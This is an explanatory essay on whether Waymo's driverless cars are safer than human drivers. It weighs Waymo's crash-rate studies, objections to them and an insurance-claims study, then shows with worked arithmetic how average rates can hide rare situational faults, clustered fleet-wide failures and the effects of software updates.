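The best evidence that driverless cars are safe on average comes from Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its driverless cars' crash rates with human benchmarks for the same cities. The driverless cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99% for the intersection figure. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, but there were so few of these that the interval ran from 39% to 99%.

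In December 2025, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported Waymo's newer claims of 80% fewer injury crashes, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. The same month, Waymo's safety chief told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than people. This is equivalent to the 92% figure, since a 92% reduction leaves 8%, or about one-twelfth, of the crashes.

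A figure like 92% can be quite uncertain when it rests on few crashes. In an invented example, driverless cars have four pedestrian crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 50, a reduction of 92%. If the human figure is treated as exact, chance variation in the driverless count means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. Even an 80% reduction would be a large improvement.

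There are reasonable objections to the comparison:

- Waymo employees wrote it, although it went through peer review and relies partly on crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA.
- People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes are missing. Waymo has to report even a low-speed contact with minor injuries, such as the one in Santa Monica.
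- The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- When Waymo suspends service in a storm, its cars have neither miles nor crashes in that storm, while the human benchmark includes both. The cars may look safer partly because other people did the difficult driving.

An insurance study addresses part of the third objection. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest car models. These percentages are quite uncertain because Waymo had only two such claims, and the study wasn't independent of the company. But the two methods have different weaknesses, and the objections can't easily account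 for a reduction as large as 80%. Waymo's cars probably do injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the roads where they operate.

### What a low average can hide

Injury rates include injuries from every kind of failure, whether it began with the weather or with a wrong requirement. A low rate over many miles is therefore evidence that the makers' errors, taken together, have not made the cars more dangerous than human drivers in ordinary driving, but it is much weaker evidence about rare faults.

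A fleet's average crash rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where w is the share of miles in each situation and r the crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have one pedestrian injury crash per million miles in every situation, and driverless cars have 0.08. Now add a situation that makes up one mile in 10,000, such as a school bus stop with the doors open, in which the driverless cars are 100 times as dangerous as people. Their average rises from 0.08 to about 0.09, and the reduction falls from 92% to 91%. Nobody could detect that change in the total, even though the cars would be extremely dangerous near the bus.

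Most of the defects in the recall table had caused no injuries when the companies filed, so they hardly affect injury statistics. AutoSpies, summarising Waymo's recall filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, none with a collision. All 11 would count as safe driving in an injury comparison, but the DMV saw them as a danger to the people working in those lanes.

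Faults shared by a whole fleet also cause crashes in clusters. For example, one Waymo hit a pickup that was being towed, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. In another cluster of errors, seven Waymos entered closed Bay Area lanes on one day in May 2026. Confidence intervals for crash rates are normally calculated as if crashes happen independently. If crashes came in pairs, there would be half as many independent events as crashes, and the uncertainty would be about 1.4 times as large.

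When crashes come in bigger clusters, the average can be badly misleading. One fleet might have ten injury crashes every year, while another has none in most years but a 10% chance each year of a shared failure that causes 100 in a morning. Both would average ten crashes a year in the long run. But the second fleet would have a 59% chance of going five years without a crash, and during that time it would look much safer than the first.

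A safety record is also less useful after a software update. Cruise introduced the fault that caused its bus crash in a release on 12 January 2023, 70 days before the crash. Waymo did not broadly deploy the release that led to its school-bus recall until mid-September 2025. Its cars had driven almost all of the 127 million miles behind its claims that December before then, so those miles could not have shown how the new software would behave around a school bus.
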